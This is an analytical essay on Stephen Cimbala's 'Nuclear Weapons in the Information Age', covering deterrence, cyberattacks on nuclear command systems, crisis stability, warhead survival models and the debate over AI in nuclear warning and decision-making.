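# Stephen Cimbala's Nuclear Weapons in the Information Age

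## The book and the problem it addresses

*Nuclear Weapons in the Information Age* is a book on nuclear strategy by Stephen J. Cimbala, a political scientist at Penn State Brandywine. Continuum, a New York academic publisher, published it in February 2012. Nuclear weapons work by threatening destruction on a scale that nobody could want, but the armed forces that own them have spent the decades since the Cold War learning to fight with precise conventional weapons and computer networks. Cimbala argues that combining nuclear threats with this kind of warfare could push a confrontation between nuclear powers out of control, and that the best available arrangement is for the United States and Russia to keep far fewer nuclear weapons.

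According to his Penn State Brandywine staff page, Cimbala received his doctorate in 1969 and has consulted for US government agencies and defence contractors. In 1999 he published *Nuclear Crisis Management and Information Warfare* in the US Army War College's journal, so the central worry of his 2012 book dated back at least thirteen years.

The book is 238 pages long, according to the University of Pennsylvania's library catalogue, with the bibliography starting on page 219. The publisher aimed it at anyone interested in arms control, defence policy or the spread of nuclear weapons. After an introduction, the first chapter compares four ways of organising a world with nuclear weapons. The second covers cyberwar and nuclear crises, and the third covers geography and arms control. The fourth discusses whether abolishing nuclear weapons is a "holy grail or dangerous temptation", and the fifth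 discusses what could follow New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty limiting deployed long-range nuclear weapons. The sixth is devoted to North Korea, the seventh covers the first use of nuclear weapons in Europe, and the eighth discusses whether small arsenals and missile defences can coexist.

Two reviews of *Nuclear Weapons in the Information Age* give the most detail on what Cimbala says in these chapters. Dennis Crawford, who taught at the Air Force Academy, wrote one for the US Air Force journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. Ali Diskaya, who had just finished a master's degree in international relations, wrote the other for a London School of Economics blog. Cimbala also wrote two articles for *Strategic Studies Quarterly* in the same years, *Nuclear Crisis Management and "Cyberwar"* (2011) and *Chasing Its Tail* (2012). They discuss many of the same topics in his own words, but their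 arguments may not all appear in the book.

### The basic ideas

McCallion (2025), in *Grand strategy*, defines deterrence as using coercive means to convince an adversary not to take an aggressive action. Nuclear deterrence does this by threatening nuclear retaliation. For example, a government that would like to destroy a rival's airfields holds back because the rival could destroy its capital in return.

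The threat is credible only if the rival could still carry it out after being attacked. Strategists call the weapons that would survive and remain usable a second-strike force. The usual example is a missile submarine on patrol, because an attacker might hit every silo and bomber base and still face the submarine's missiles. On this view, a state needs enough such weapons but gains little from having more than its opponent. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* makes this case and adds that capability beyond the threshold signals offensive intent and invites countermeasures.

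Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. Two states with submarines at sea probably have it, but states that keep all their missiles at a few known bases do not, because both governments know that whichever fires first disarms the other. This tempts each side toward preemption, which means striking first in the belief that the other is about to attack. In his 2011 article Cimbala quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who thought preemption might be the only rational reason to start an all-out nuclear war. If Jervis was right, the risk of such a war depends heavily on what each government believes the other is about to do. Preventive war, by contrast, means attacking now to head off a danger that has yet to mature. Crawford offers the US intervention in Iraq as an example.

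When radars and satellites report incoming missiles, a leader can fire back before they land (launch on warning) or absorb the attack and then retaliate (riding out the attack). Launching on warning saves the missiles that the attack would have destroyed, but it starts a nuclear war if the report came from a faulty sensor. Riding out the attack avoids that risk, but if the attack is real, the leader loses part of the force and might be killed.

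Cimbala's 2011 definition of information warfare covers anything a state or other group does to exploit information and its processing for advantage while preventing an opponent from doing the same. A virus that sits in an enemy's communications network and alters messages would count. He concedes that the definition is broad, since it includes both cyberwar, which he associates mainly with states and conventional battle, and "netwar", a looser kind of conflict between societies in which non-state groups do more of the fighting.

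The last term, "the second nuclear age", refers to the period since the Cold War, with more nuclear states and more varied nuclear dangers. North Korea is the standard example, a small state with its own regional quarrels and reasons for wanting the bomb.

### Two arts of war

The publisher describes the book as a study of the "unplanned coexistence of two distinct arts of war". One relies on mass destruction, where a hydrogen bomb aimed at a city hardly needs to be accurate and its owner hopes never to use it. The other relies on precision and information, where the attacker finds the target exactly, hits it with a conventional weapon, and keeps the enemy from seeing what is going on. The United States largely did this against Iraq in 1991, the example Cimbala uses in the 2011 article.

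According to the jacket summary in the Pennsylvania catalogue, the Soviet Union collapsed just as the information age reached warfare, and people generally expected that military influence would now depend on skill with information. Nuclear weapons nevertheless survived as "niche" weapons, attractive to states that had dangerous neighbours, feared nuclear blackmail, or might face a conventional war that could escalate. In a later book, *Getting Nuclear Weapons Right* (2017), Cimbala suggested that American superiority in conventional weapons invites other states to treat nuclear ones as an "equalizer". If so, success in information-age warfare increases demand for nuclear weapons.

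The contradiction is most serious in a crisis. Blinding the enemy is an obvious advantage in a conventional war, but in a nuclear confrontation each government badly needs the other to see that no attack is coming. In Diskaya's summary of the argument, avoiding war in such a confrontation requires clear and uninterrupted communications, which cyberwar is meant to disrupt. On page 206, Cimbala imagines a nuclear state that suddenly finds holes in its warning systems and chooses preemption over riding out the attack.

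The book uses "information age" in a fairly narrow sense, which Crawford took to mean networked communications and intelligence. He found no discussion of how states are modernising the systems that control their nuclear weapons. This omission matters because the danger Cimbala describes involves those systems.

### What deterrence used to take for granted

According to the publisher, nuclear deterrence originally depended on Cold War politics, rational deterrence theory, mutual vulnerability, and limits on the spread of information and technology. These have not all weakened to the same degree.

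The clearest change since the Cold War is political. The abstract of Cimbala's earlier book *Nuclear Weapons and Cooperative Security in the 21st Century* (2010) partly attributes the stability of the first nuclear age to the dominance of two superpowers. Each had one main opponent, and an arms treaty needed only two signatures. By 2017 Cimbala counted at least nine nuclear-weapon states. Luebkemeier (2025), writing for the Berlin research institute SWP, argues that China's continuing build-up has since opened a new nuclear era, in which China and Russia both regard the United States as their global antagonist.

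In rational deterrence theory, leaders weigh gains against losses and hold back when retaliation would do too much damage. Cimbala's 2011 article includes an objection from the strategist Keith Payne that even rational opponents can surprise us, because we misread their values and goals. This is a better objection than the familiar one that some leaders are mad. Terrorists are a harder case because they have no capital city to threaten. In a review of Cimbala's earlier book, *Nuclear Weapons and Cooperative Security in the 21st Century*, Zengin (2020) reports that Cimbala judged nuclear weapons a poor tool against terrorism, and complains that he gave too little attention to why terrorists ignore them.

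Mutual vulnerability, or mutual assured destruction in older usage, means that each side can destroy the other no matter who fires first. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, argued that it was eroding. The American arsenal had steadily improved while Russia's decayed and China modernised at a "glacial pace", and a simple model of a nuclear exchange suggested to them that a US first strike could conceivably disarm both countries' long-range forces. They expected the balance to keep shifting in America's favour. That forecast has held up poorly for China, and Luebkemeier thinks new technology is unlikely to end mutual assured destruction. Mutual vulnerability therefore looks contested rather than gone, which matters for the book because Cimbala's proposal for smaller arsenals depends on it.

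The fourth assumption concerns the spread of nuclear knowledge and digital weapons. Knowledge of how to build a bomb has spread, although Diskaya notes that getting one remains very difficult for states and terrorists alike. Digital weapons are far easier to acquire, and they create a danger that had no close equivalent for Cold War planners. In his 2011 article, Cimbala points out that cyberattackers can hide their identities and work through third parties without those parties' knowledge, so outsiders could provoke a war between two rivals.

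### Four ways to live with the bomb

Chapter one sorts the possible responses into what Cimbala calls regimes. Crawford lists them as mutual deterrence, nuclear primacy, defence dominance and nuclear abolition, and reports that Cimbala traces the history and modern application of each, then uses them as a framework for the rest of the book. Cimbala's 2010 book opens with a chapter of the same title, which Zengin summarises regime by regime. The historical examples below come from that earlier chapter, which parallels the 2012 one but may differ from it.

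Mutual deterrence, the balance of terror of the mature Cold War, requires a state to maintain a second-strike force and tolerate its opponent having one too. The government leaves its own population exposed to attack and relies on its opponent's fear of retaliation.

Under nuclear primacy, one state rejects that bargain and acquires the ability to disarm its rivals in a first strike. Zengin's example is the United States before the first Soviet nuclear test. Primacy requires accurate weapons, excellent intelligence on where the enemy's forces are, and constant investment as those forces move or multiply. It also gives the weaker side a strong incentive to adopt launch on warning, which makes crises less stable.

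Under defence dominance, states would rely on shooting missiles down instead of threatening retaliation. The 2010 chapter links the idea with Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. It requires defences that work against a large attack, and the record of building them is discouraging. *Strategic Assessment 2025* (2025), a volume from the US National Defense University, describes Reagan's missile defence programme as technologically unsuccessful and exceptionally expensive. Cimbala wrote in 2017 that missile defence still could not replace deterrence by retaliation. Defences also create a political problem, because a state that builds good ones and keeps its offensive missiles may look to its neighbours as if it is preparing to strike first.

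Abolition is the most demanding option, because every nuclear state would have to dismantle its weapons and trust the others to have done the same. President Obama endorsed the goal in Prague in 2009 but said he might not live to see it. Eight years later, Cimbala found no keen interest in it among the nine nuclear-armed governments.

Zengin objects that the 2010 chapter does little more than classify Cold War history. This seems a little harsh on the categories, which make it easy to see what a given policy commits a state to and which policies undercut each other. For example, a government cannot pursue primacy and expect its rival to accept mutual deterrence. Crawford found that Cimbala stays balanced among the four categories until the final chapter, where he favors "limited deterrence" with small arsenals.

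### The world of 2010 to 2012

Cimbala was writing at a hopeful moment for arms control, though optimism was already fading. The United States and Russia had agreed New START in 2010, and it took effect the following year, limiting each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed launchers. The treaty was part of the "reset", the Obama administration's attempt to repair relations with Moscow. In *Chasing Its Tail*, which appeared a few months after the book, Cimbala described the reset as "under siege" in American domestic politics. Russian leaders were also warning that US missile defences in Europe endangered their deterrent. Vladimir Putin returned to the Russian presidency in 2012, and Russia annexed Crimea two years after the book came out.

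Meanwhile, actual cases of cyberwar had begun to appear. In 2010 the Stuxnet worm attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, and Iran had to rebuild centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its Natanz plant. Many observers attributed the worm to Israel, the United States or both. A German expert whom Cimbala cites in the 2011 article thought it might have set the Iranian programme back two years, nearly as effectively as a military strike and without deaths. In its first formal cyber strategy, issued in July 2011, the Pentagon said that some attacks on American information systems could count as acts of war.

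The other example is Russia's five-day war with Georgia in August 2008. As the fighting began, hackers reportedly hit about 38 Georgian and Western websites, including those of Georgian government offices and the US and British embassies. Cimbala says in *Chasing Its Tail* that the campaign appeared to be centrally directed, though he adds in a note that sympathetic criminal groups, rather than the Russian government, may have carried it out.

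Neither case was a nuclear crisis, because Iran had no bomb and Russia made no explicit nuclear threats over Georgia. Cimbala acknowledged in the 2011 article that no Cold War crisis had involved states with both nuclear weapons and advanced information weapons, so he had to reason from older crises and hypothetical ones. He wrote, for example, that if Georgia had already joined NATO in August 2008, Russia's nuclear arsenal would have been a far more visible part of the war.

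## How cyberattacks could make a nuclear crisis harder to control

Cimbala's Spring 2011 article covers the same subject as the book's second chapter and lays out the reasoning step by step. He uses a test from the political scientist Patrick Morgan, which says a crisis has begun when one state has identified a specific hostile intention in another, the two have exchanged threats, and they must now decide how to respond. The two states are then rivals who also need each other's cooperation, because neither can avoid a war alone.

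Cimbala thinks that to control a nuclear crisis, governments need clear communication, time to decide, a way for either side to back down without humiliation, and an accurate picture of what the other side intends and can do. He argues that information warfare can damage all four. Much of his evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and the two governments spent thirteen days looking for a way out. That crisis involved no cyberattacks, so it is mainly evidence of how much can go wrong without them.

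### Garbled signals and severed links

In a crisis, each side has to tell the other how it sees the situation. The two sides can keep the crisis under control even if their interests conflict, as long as enough messages arrive and the recipient understands them. Information also has to pass accurately within each government, from the warning radars to the president and from the president to the forces.

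Cimbala imagines that one side has planted a virus in the other's communications network, and that it starts to alter or destroy data during the crisis. The virus might make it harder for the victim to organise an attack, as its makers intended, but it might also change the meaning of a message. Suppose a government means to signal resolve, but its opponent receives a message that suggests it is willing to yield. The sender believes the message got through and sees no reason to repeat it. The opponent presses on and meets resistance it did not expect, and the confrontation becomes much more dangerous.

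This is probably the least convincing of his examples. Governments in a crisis usually signal through several channels at once, including speeches, ambassadors and troop movements, so a virus would have to distort enough of them in the same way to mislead the other side.

A more serious danger is that leaders could lose contact with their own commanders. Political leaders may have authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under a few narrow conditions, an arrangement known as predelegation. It relies on the commanders judging correctly whether those conditions hold. If an attack cuts their communications, they might think the situation far more desperate than it is, and the leaders would not know this. Cimbala gives the example of an American missile submarine under attack during the Cold War, whose officers might have decided together to launch because they had received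 no orders to the contrary.

### Less time and worse warning

Cimbala uses the crisis of July 1914 to show the effects of time pressure. Leaders in Berlin, St Petersburg and Vienna all believed they would suffer decisive losses unless they mobilised and attacked promptly, and their timetables were too rigid to let anyone slow down. A cyberattack could create the same urgency, because a government that finds false data in its command network cannot easily tell how far the damage extends and may want to act while it still can.

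The American nuclear war plan of the Cold War depended on warheads arriving at set times and on precise estimates of the damage each would do. Cimbala thinks bad data in part of the system would have led to repeated attacks on the same targets, and quite possibly to some on friendly installations.

Haste also makes warning less reliable. A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening. (Cimbala calls the missed attack a Type I error and the false alarm a Type II error, the reverse of the usual statistical convention.) Normally, more sensitive equipment misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. However, Cimbala quotes Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, who argued that both error rates rise in a crisis. Warning crews learn how the other side's forces routinely behave, and those forces behave differently in a crisis.

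How much an alarm should worry leaders depends on how likely they already thought an attack was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and has a one in a thousand chance of giving a false alarm on a day without an attack. If leaders think the chance of an attack that day is one in a million, an alarm should raise their estimate only to about one in a thousand. If they start from one in a hundred, as they might in a crisis, the same alarm should raise it to about 91%.

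Now suppose leaders learn that an intruder has been in the network, making false alarms a hundred times more likely. The probability that an alarm signals a real attack falls from 91% to 9%. On this arithmetic, a cyberattack that leaders know about should make them trust alarms less and hold their fire, which counts against Cimbala's argument. But they would also have to consider that the intrusion might be the start of a real attack. If it persuades them, before any alarm, that an attack is as likely as not, an alarm would raise the probability to 91% again.

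### Fewer ways out

The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because President Kennedy gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, something in return for backing down. Kennedy publicly committed the United States not to attack Cuba and privately agreed to remove the Jupiter medium-range missiles it had stationed with NATO allies. Cimbala writes that Kennedy and his advisers took some days to realize that humiliating Khrushchev would hurt them too, by making him less interested in a settlement.

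Several of Kennedy's advisers argued for an air strike and an invasion throughout the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis. Cimbala thinks they might well have prevailed if there had been less time, or if Kennedy had not deliberately organised the discussion to bring out alternatives. Even on an ordinary day, people in any organisation tend to accept the first option that seems good enough. If a cyberattack fills their networks with junk data, officials will ask worse questions and fall back on procedures written years earlier. States that rely on launch on warning are especially exposed because they have left themselves so little time to check whether their first impression was wrong.

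Cimbala also briefly wonders how a WikiLeaks-style disclosure would have affected the Cuban crisis, but he does not pursue the idea. Such a leak would most obviously have threatened the Jupiter promise. If hackers had published it midway through the crisis, Kennedy might have had to disown a concession that helped to end the confrontation. This seems more realistic than the altered message, since hackers have often stolen and published private documents.

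### False pictures of intent

When a state puts its forces on alert, it wants to show that it is ready for the worst but will not attack if the other side holds still. Cimbala points out that this mixed message is hard to send even in good conditions. Leaders may also not fully control what their forces are doing. A higher alert can activate more permissive rules for using force, which the head of government who ordered the alert might not know about.

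At the tensest point of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and both sides sent up fighters. Khrushchev later told Kennedy that Soviet air defences might have taken the plane for a bomber, or for a reconnaissance flight ahead of an attack. Moscow gave the Americans the benefit of the doubt, and US fighters escorted the plane back to Alaska. Cimbala notes that nobody has fully explained why the flight went ahead, and suspects bureaucratic inertia.

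A cyberattack could produce more such incidents by feeding false images into each side's intelligence. It could also make it harder for each side to give the other the benefit of the doubt. In a later book chapter, *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age*, Cimbala and Lowther observe that the U-2 never threatened either side's ability to command its nuclear forces, which made it easier for the Soviets to hold back. If Soviet radars had started failing an hour earlier, a Soviet general might have judged the same aircraft differently.

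### The "preemption button"

Cimbala warns that a state that finds holes in its warning systems might "press the preemption button instead of waiting to ride out the attack" (p. 206), a passage that Crawford and Diskaya both quote. The holes could come from a fault, espionage or the start of an attack, and the state's leaders would have to guess which. Anyone planning a first strike would want to blind the victim first, so the leaders could reasonably interpret the holes as the start of an attack.

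A secure second-strike force removes only part of this temptation. Submarines at sea will survive whatever happens to the radars, but they still need orders, and a leader who expects to lose the means of sending those orders has a reason to send them early.

Cimbala doubts that governments can adopt the obvious remedy of staying out of each other's nuclear networks. Each military wants access to the enemy's networks to learn whether a nuclear attack is coming and, if possible, to obstruct it. But each government also needs to tell the other side reliably that it wants to de-escalate, that it will do so if the other reciprocates, and that events may soon get out of control. Code planted to warn of an attack can look much like code planted for sabotage, so a state that finds an intruder in its command system is unlikely to believe reassurances from the government responsible.

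Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay later explained the mechanism behind this danger more explicitly in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), which Cimbala cites in his more recent articles. A state has to show its nuclear capabilities to deter anyone with them, but it has to hide its cyber capabilities because a rival who learns of one can repair the flaw it exploits. If one state has secretly found a way to disable its rival's nuclear command network, it stands firm in a crisis because it expects to win. Its rival also stands firm because it believes its own deterrent still works, and the first state cannot correct this belief without giving up its advantage. This improves on Cimbala's account because it shows how both governments can act sensibly on what they know and still end up at war, without anyone panicking or misreading a message.

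### How well the argument holds up

Cimbala reasons from past and hypothetical crises, so he has no measurements of how likely any of these failures are. Such measurements may be impossible to obtain. In *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War*, Cimbala (2022) quotes Blair's view that there are no widely accepted methods for calculating how command systems would perform in wartime, and no way to test such a calculation. Cimbala and Lowther, writing after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, still say that a cyberattack on nuclear command systems in a crisis "has yet to take place".

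The war in Ukraine complicates the argument that cyberattacks could make a nuclear crisis harder to control. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) reports that in 2022 US agencies saw a 50% chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if the Ukrainian counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Russia and the United States both had advanced cyber forces by then, but cyberattacks did not lead to nuclear escalation. This is only one case, and the two countries were not fighting each other directly, but it suggests that cyber powers can get through a period of serious nuclear danger.

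The Cold War evidence is more mixed than the book suggests. According to Crawford, Cimbala argues that slow communication helped to avert catastrophe by giving decision-makers time to think, both in 1962 and in 1983, when Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer might be cover for a first strike. But slowness was also a hazard in 1962, when urgent messages took hours to arrive, and Washington and Moscow set up a hotline the following year for that reason. In 1983, American leaders were hardly using the time to weigh their options. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990, in a report that Cimbala quotes, that US intelligence had for years given too little weight to the possibility that the Soviet fear was real.

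Cimbala also concedes that cyber operations might sometimes help. The United States could use information warfare aggressively from the start, without ever mentioning its own nuclear weapons, against an opponent with few or no nuclear weapons and weaker conventional forces. His argument that cyberattacks could make a crisis harder to control therefore applies only when the target can retaliate with serious nuclear damage.

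Reviewers of Cimbala's *Nuclear Crisis Management and Deterrence* (2018) raised another objection. They asked why leaders who wanted to end a crisis would authorise cyberwar during it, when it would make more sense to save the weapon for a first strike. Cimbala accepts the logic but replies that a cyberattack could also be a form of bargaining, for example by making the other side doubt that its missiles would work. He gives a better answer elsewhere in the article, where he argues that malware planted long before the crisis might activate unexpectedly or escape its makers' control, even if nobody makes a foolish decision during the crisis.

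Crawford's complaint that the book leaves out the modernisation of nuclear command systems is harder to answer. Whether an intruder can blind a warning network or forge an order depends on how those systems were built. According to Cimbala and Lowther, the United States relied on analogue equipment for much of the Cold War, then skipped an overhaul due in the 1990s because the Soviet Union had collapsed. They think it was almost impossible to feed false information into the Cold War networks. To support its warning, the book therefore needed to explain which systems were vulnerable and which were too old to hack.

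### How Cimbala revised the argument

The argument changed little in a quarter of a century. Cimbala published the four requirements, the ways to damage them and the Cuban examples in 1999 in almost the same words that he used in 2011. The 1999 version also describes a 1995 conference in Moscow, which he later left out. A Russian speaker there said that Russia reserved the right to answer strategic information attacks with nuclear weapons, first against the forces carrying them out and then against the aggressor state. A speech is weaker evidence than official doctrine, but this one suggests that a state might deliberately treat a cyberattack as grounds for nuclear war, which is a simpler danger than misunderstanding.

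In 1999 Cimbala also worried that Russia's lack of money to modernise its warning and command systems could encourage it to rely on launching promptly. He described crippling an opponent's intelligence and command systems as at best a necessary condition for managing a crisis successfully. By 2011 he thought that doing so might work against controlling the conflict. He had also added Stuxnet, interference by third parties, and the dilemma between penetrating networks and communicating to his analysis.

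In 2018 Cimbala discussed "left-of-launch" attacks, which disable missiles before or during launch and which the United States had apparently used against North Korea. He asked whether a state under such an attack would be intimidated or would fire its missiles for fear of losing them. Drawing on the cyberwar analyst Martin Libicki, he also argued that crisis management has time to work when there is little pressure to respond quickly, a temporary loss is tolerable, and there is reason to give the other side some benefit of the doubt. These conditions give readers a way to tell dangerous crises from manageable ones, which the book's argument needed.

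The 2022 version adds a false alarm that happened when there was no crisis. On 25 January 1995, a US-Norwegian research rocket launched to study the northern lights set off Russia's missile warning system, and President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. He waited and received confirmation that there was no attack. Cimbala uses the episode to show that the danger outlived the Cold War. It is also an example of leaders waiting out a false warning, probably helped by Russia's officially friendly relations with Washington.

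Two other changes in 2022 matter more for the book. Cimbala proposes a direct link between the US and Russian cyber commands and regular war games, though he warns that other states might see the games as preparation to attack them. He also acknowledges that smaller nuclear arsenals could make cyberattacks more dangerous. The huge Cold War forces had so much redundancy that fairly simple warning and command systems were good enough. A state with few weapons has more reason to fear losing them and to strike first, which is a problem for the reductions he recommended in 2012.

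Cimbala and Lowther partly answer Crawford's complaint. They discuss the digital rebuilding of American nuclear command, control and communications, and expect Russian and Chinese hackers to target the new system. They consider deception more dangerous than destruction because leaders who cannot trust their information lose the confidence to wait. They also drop the confusing error labels. Rather unexpectedly, they suggest that shared vulnerability to intrusion might help deter nuclear powers from acting too aggressively. If so, cyber weapons could sometimes stabilise a confrontation, but Cimbala and Lowther do not develop the point.

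### Digital command systems and AI

Much of the recent writing shares the book's concern about command systems. In the abstract of a Stanford talk, CISAC's *Strategic Stability during the Cold War and Beyond* (2026), Robert Litwak argues that the incentive to strike first in a crisis has revived, with China now a third major nuclear power. He expects a first strike to come through cyberspace and outer space, most likely against nuclear command systems, and to be highly escalatory. Bunn raises the possibility that a state would widen the war by answering a devastating cyberattack with conventional strikes. Both claims are expert judgements rather than new measurements.

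AI appears late in Cimbala's work. In 2022 he listed it among the tools that provide intelligence in a crisis, and warned against handing nuclear warning, attack assessment and response to AI on the assumption that it is faster and more accurate than people. He thought it would be tempting to let the technology decide. His co-author Lowther had been more open to the idea. In 2019 Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, of the Air Force Institute of Technology, argued that the United States might need an AI-based system that could direct a nuclear response, because new weapons were leaving presidents too little time. Cimbala and Lowther make no such proposal in their chapter. They discuss "digital decision tools" and warn that technology which speeds up finding and hitting targets can reduce understanding of the consequences.

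Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Herbert Lin also argues for considering the benefits in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). He finds most of the discussion negative and considers the fears reasonable but incomplete. A tool that spotted false data or checked one sensor against another would help with the problem on page 206. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence.

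Governments have so far concentrated on the launch decision. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees growing international consensus on this. But Cimbala's argument suggests that much of the danger arises earlier, when leaders are working out what is happening and how long they have. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams reports that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across nuclear enterprises. She doubts that human control means much if AI leaves people so little time that they must rely on it to keep up, and wants every nuclear state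 to conduct independent, periodic reviews of its systems.

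## How many warheads are enough: minimum deterrence, missile defences and conventional strike

The book proposes that the United States and Russia each keep at most 1,000 deployed long-range nuclear weapons, or possibly 500. Diskaya (2013), in *Book Review*, quotes Cimbala's claim on page 202 that either ceiling would leave "adequate numbers of surviving and retaliating weapons to ensure deterrence and crisis stability". New START allowed 1,550, so a ceiling of 1,000 would cut the limit by about a third, and 500 would cut it by about two-thirds.

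This is a form of minimum deterrence, which means keeping only as many nuclear weapons as deterrence requires. Cimbala and Korb (2024) place it between abolition and the Cold War standard of assured destruction, which required thousands of warheads. In their version, a state needs a force and a command system that can survive an attack, but keeps nothing on high alert in peacetime.

A ceiling of 1,000 was not radical at the time. Cimbala (2013) wrote in *Missile Defenses and Nuclear Arms Reductions* that the Obama administration was reportedly studying limits of 1,100, 800 and 400. In June 2013 Obama said in Berlin that he was interested in cutting American and Russian deployed weapons by about a third. Going far below 1,000 would be harder. According to the abstract of Cimbala's article *Minimum deterrence and missile defenses* (2011), it would depend on restraint by other nuclear states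 and cooperation over missile defence.

The real totals would also exceed the ceiling. New START counted each bomber as one weapon, however many it could carry. In 2016 Russia had 70 bombers with room for about 800 weapons, according to figures in Cimbala (2017, in *Nuclear Arms Control*). He expected a limit of 1,000 to allow several hundred more weapons under the same rule.

### How many would survive

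Whether 1,000 weapons are enough depends on how many a state could still fire after an attack. Cimbala estimates that number in his Summer 2012 article, *Chasing Its Tail*, using a model he adapted from James Tritten's. The book has its own graphs, which may differ from the article's.

The model calculates how many warheads a country would have left for retaliation if the other struck first. It covers four combinations of alert level and response. Forces are either on day-to-day alert, the normal peacetime state, or on generated alert, when a government has readied them for a crisis, for example by sending more submarines to sea and arming its bombers. At either level, leaders can launch on warning or ride out the attack. In the 2017 article, Cimbala repeated the exercise with a different model, by James Scouras. The table gives both sets of results for a limit of 1,000 weapons a side.

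| Condition | Russia, 2012 | US, 2012 | Russia, 2017 | US, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated alert, launch on warning | 439 | 442 | 830 | 830 |
| Generated alert, riding out the attack | 366 | 368 | 538 | 563 |
| Day-to-day alert, launch on warning | 292 | 295 | 401 | 622 |
| Day-to-day alert, riding out the attack | 219 | 221 | 78 | 379 |

The proposal looks safe on the 2012 figures. Russia has 219 warheads to retaliate with even in the worst case, and it still has 115 at the 500-warhead limit.

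However, readers cannot check how Cimbala got these figures. He does not give the accuracy of the attacking missiles, the number of warheads aimed at each silo or the share of submarines at sea, either in this article or in his 2013 and 2014 articles, which use the same model. It is unclear, for instance, why Russia loses more than half its weapons even when it launches them before the attack lands.

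The figures for the four conditions are also fixed multiples of the best case, which is generated alert with launch on warning. Riding out the attack on generated alert always leaves five-sixths of the best-case figure. Day-to-day alert leaves two-thirds with launch on warning and half without it. These ratios are the same for both countries and at every ceiling, so they must be assumptions rather than findings. They are also implausible, because the two forces operate differently. In the 2017 article, the United States has about two-thirds of its available submarine warheads ready to fire on an ordinary day, while Russia has only a fifth.

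The results also depend heavily on the choice of hypothetical forces. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Cyber* (Cimbala 2014), Russia's best case at the 1,000 limit drops from 439 to 342, which is fewer than the 366 in the 2013 article at a limit of 800. Cimbala says the forces are notional but does not explain the change.

The 2017 article is more useful because it shows each step of its calculation. In one case, Russia is on day-to-day alert and absorbs the attack before retaliating. It starts with 994 weapons, of which 928 are available. Only 446 of those are on alert, because most of the submarine warheads are not ready and the bombers are not armed. The attack destroys nine-tenths of the land-based missile warheads and half of the submarine warheads on alert, leaving 86, of which 78 reach their targets.

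If Russia launched on warning from the same peacetime alert, 401 warheads would arrive, about five times the 78 that would arrive if it waited. In the 2012 model, launching on warning increases the number by only a third. Under the later figures, Russian leaders therefore have a much stronger reason to fire before they are sure an attack is real, a danger Cimbala warns about elsewhere in the book. Seventy-eight warheads might well deter an attack, but a force does not provide crisis stability if waiting reduces it this much.

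Even at New START's limit of 1,550, only 101 Russian warheads arrive in the same model's worst case, compared with 78 at a limit of 1,000. The lower ceiling is therefore not the main cause of this problem. Russia would gain far more by keeping more submarines at sea than by keeping the extra warheads.

Cimbala and Korb say that under a limit of 1,000 weapons, either country could retaliate with more than 500. This assumes the country has already put its forces on generated alert before the attack. But their own definition of minimum deterrence rules out high alert in peacetime, so a surprise attack on an ordinary day is the harder test.

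### Adding missile defences and cyberattacks

Missile defences would reduce the retaliation further. In the 2012 article, Cimbala supposes that each country's missile and air defences together stop 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the warheads fired at it. He assumes that the retaliating forces were on generated alert and rode out the attack before firing. Defences that stop 80% cut the number of Russian warheads that get through from 366 to 73, or from 191 to 38 at the 500 limit.

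Cimbala calls the scale "arbitrary" in his 2013 article because nobody knows how well strategic defences would work against a real attack, so the percentages are not predictions. In 2012 he described the top of the range as optimistic. He concluded that small forces could probably still deter, but that better defences would leave planners with fewer targets to choose from. Very good defences might also push the other side toward launch on warning or building more missiles.

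Another calculation in the same article adds a cyberattack, which could disable weapons indirectly by disrupting the systems that command them. Cimbala assumes the cyberattack puts as many weapons out of action as the physical attack. Russia's worst case then falls from 219 warheads to 98 at the 1,000 limit, and from 115 to 56 at the 500 limit.

The meaning of "as many" is unclear here. At the 1,000 limit, Cimbala reduces Russia's figure by about 55% under all four conditions, which leaves about 98 warheads in the worst case. But in that case Russia has already lost 78% of its permitted weapons, and losing 78% of the remainder would leave only about 48.

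The article never combines cyberattacks with missile defences. If defences that stop 80% of warheads faced the 56 in the cyberattack case, about 11 would get through. In the 2017 model, only 39 Russian warheads arrive in the worst case under the 500-warhead limit, so the same defences would let through about 8 even without a cyberattack.

Cimbala often quotes McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, who wrote that ten bombs on ten cities would be a "disaster beyond history". By Bundy's standard, even these remnants would be enough to deter a sane attacker. But the attacker might hope that slightly better luck would reduce 11 to zero, and the other side's leaders would know this and be more tempted to fire early. The 500 limit therefore looks much riskier than the 1,000 limit if both cyberattacks and missile defences improve. Cimbala conceded in his 2014 article that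 small arsenals may be more exposed to cyberattack, and he repeated the point in 2022.

### What the remaining warheads would hit

A few hundred warheads are too few for some traditional war plans. If Russia or the United States used them against the other side's remaining nuclear forces, it would soon run out and have nothing left to bargain with. It could easily destroy cities, but Cimbala thinks threatening to do so makes sense only as a last reserve, to stop the enemy from doing the same.

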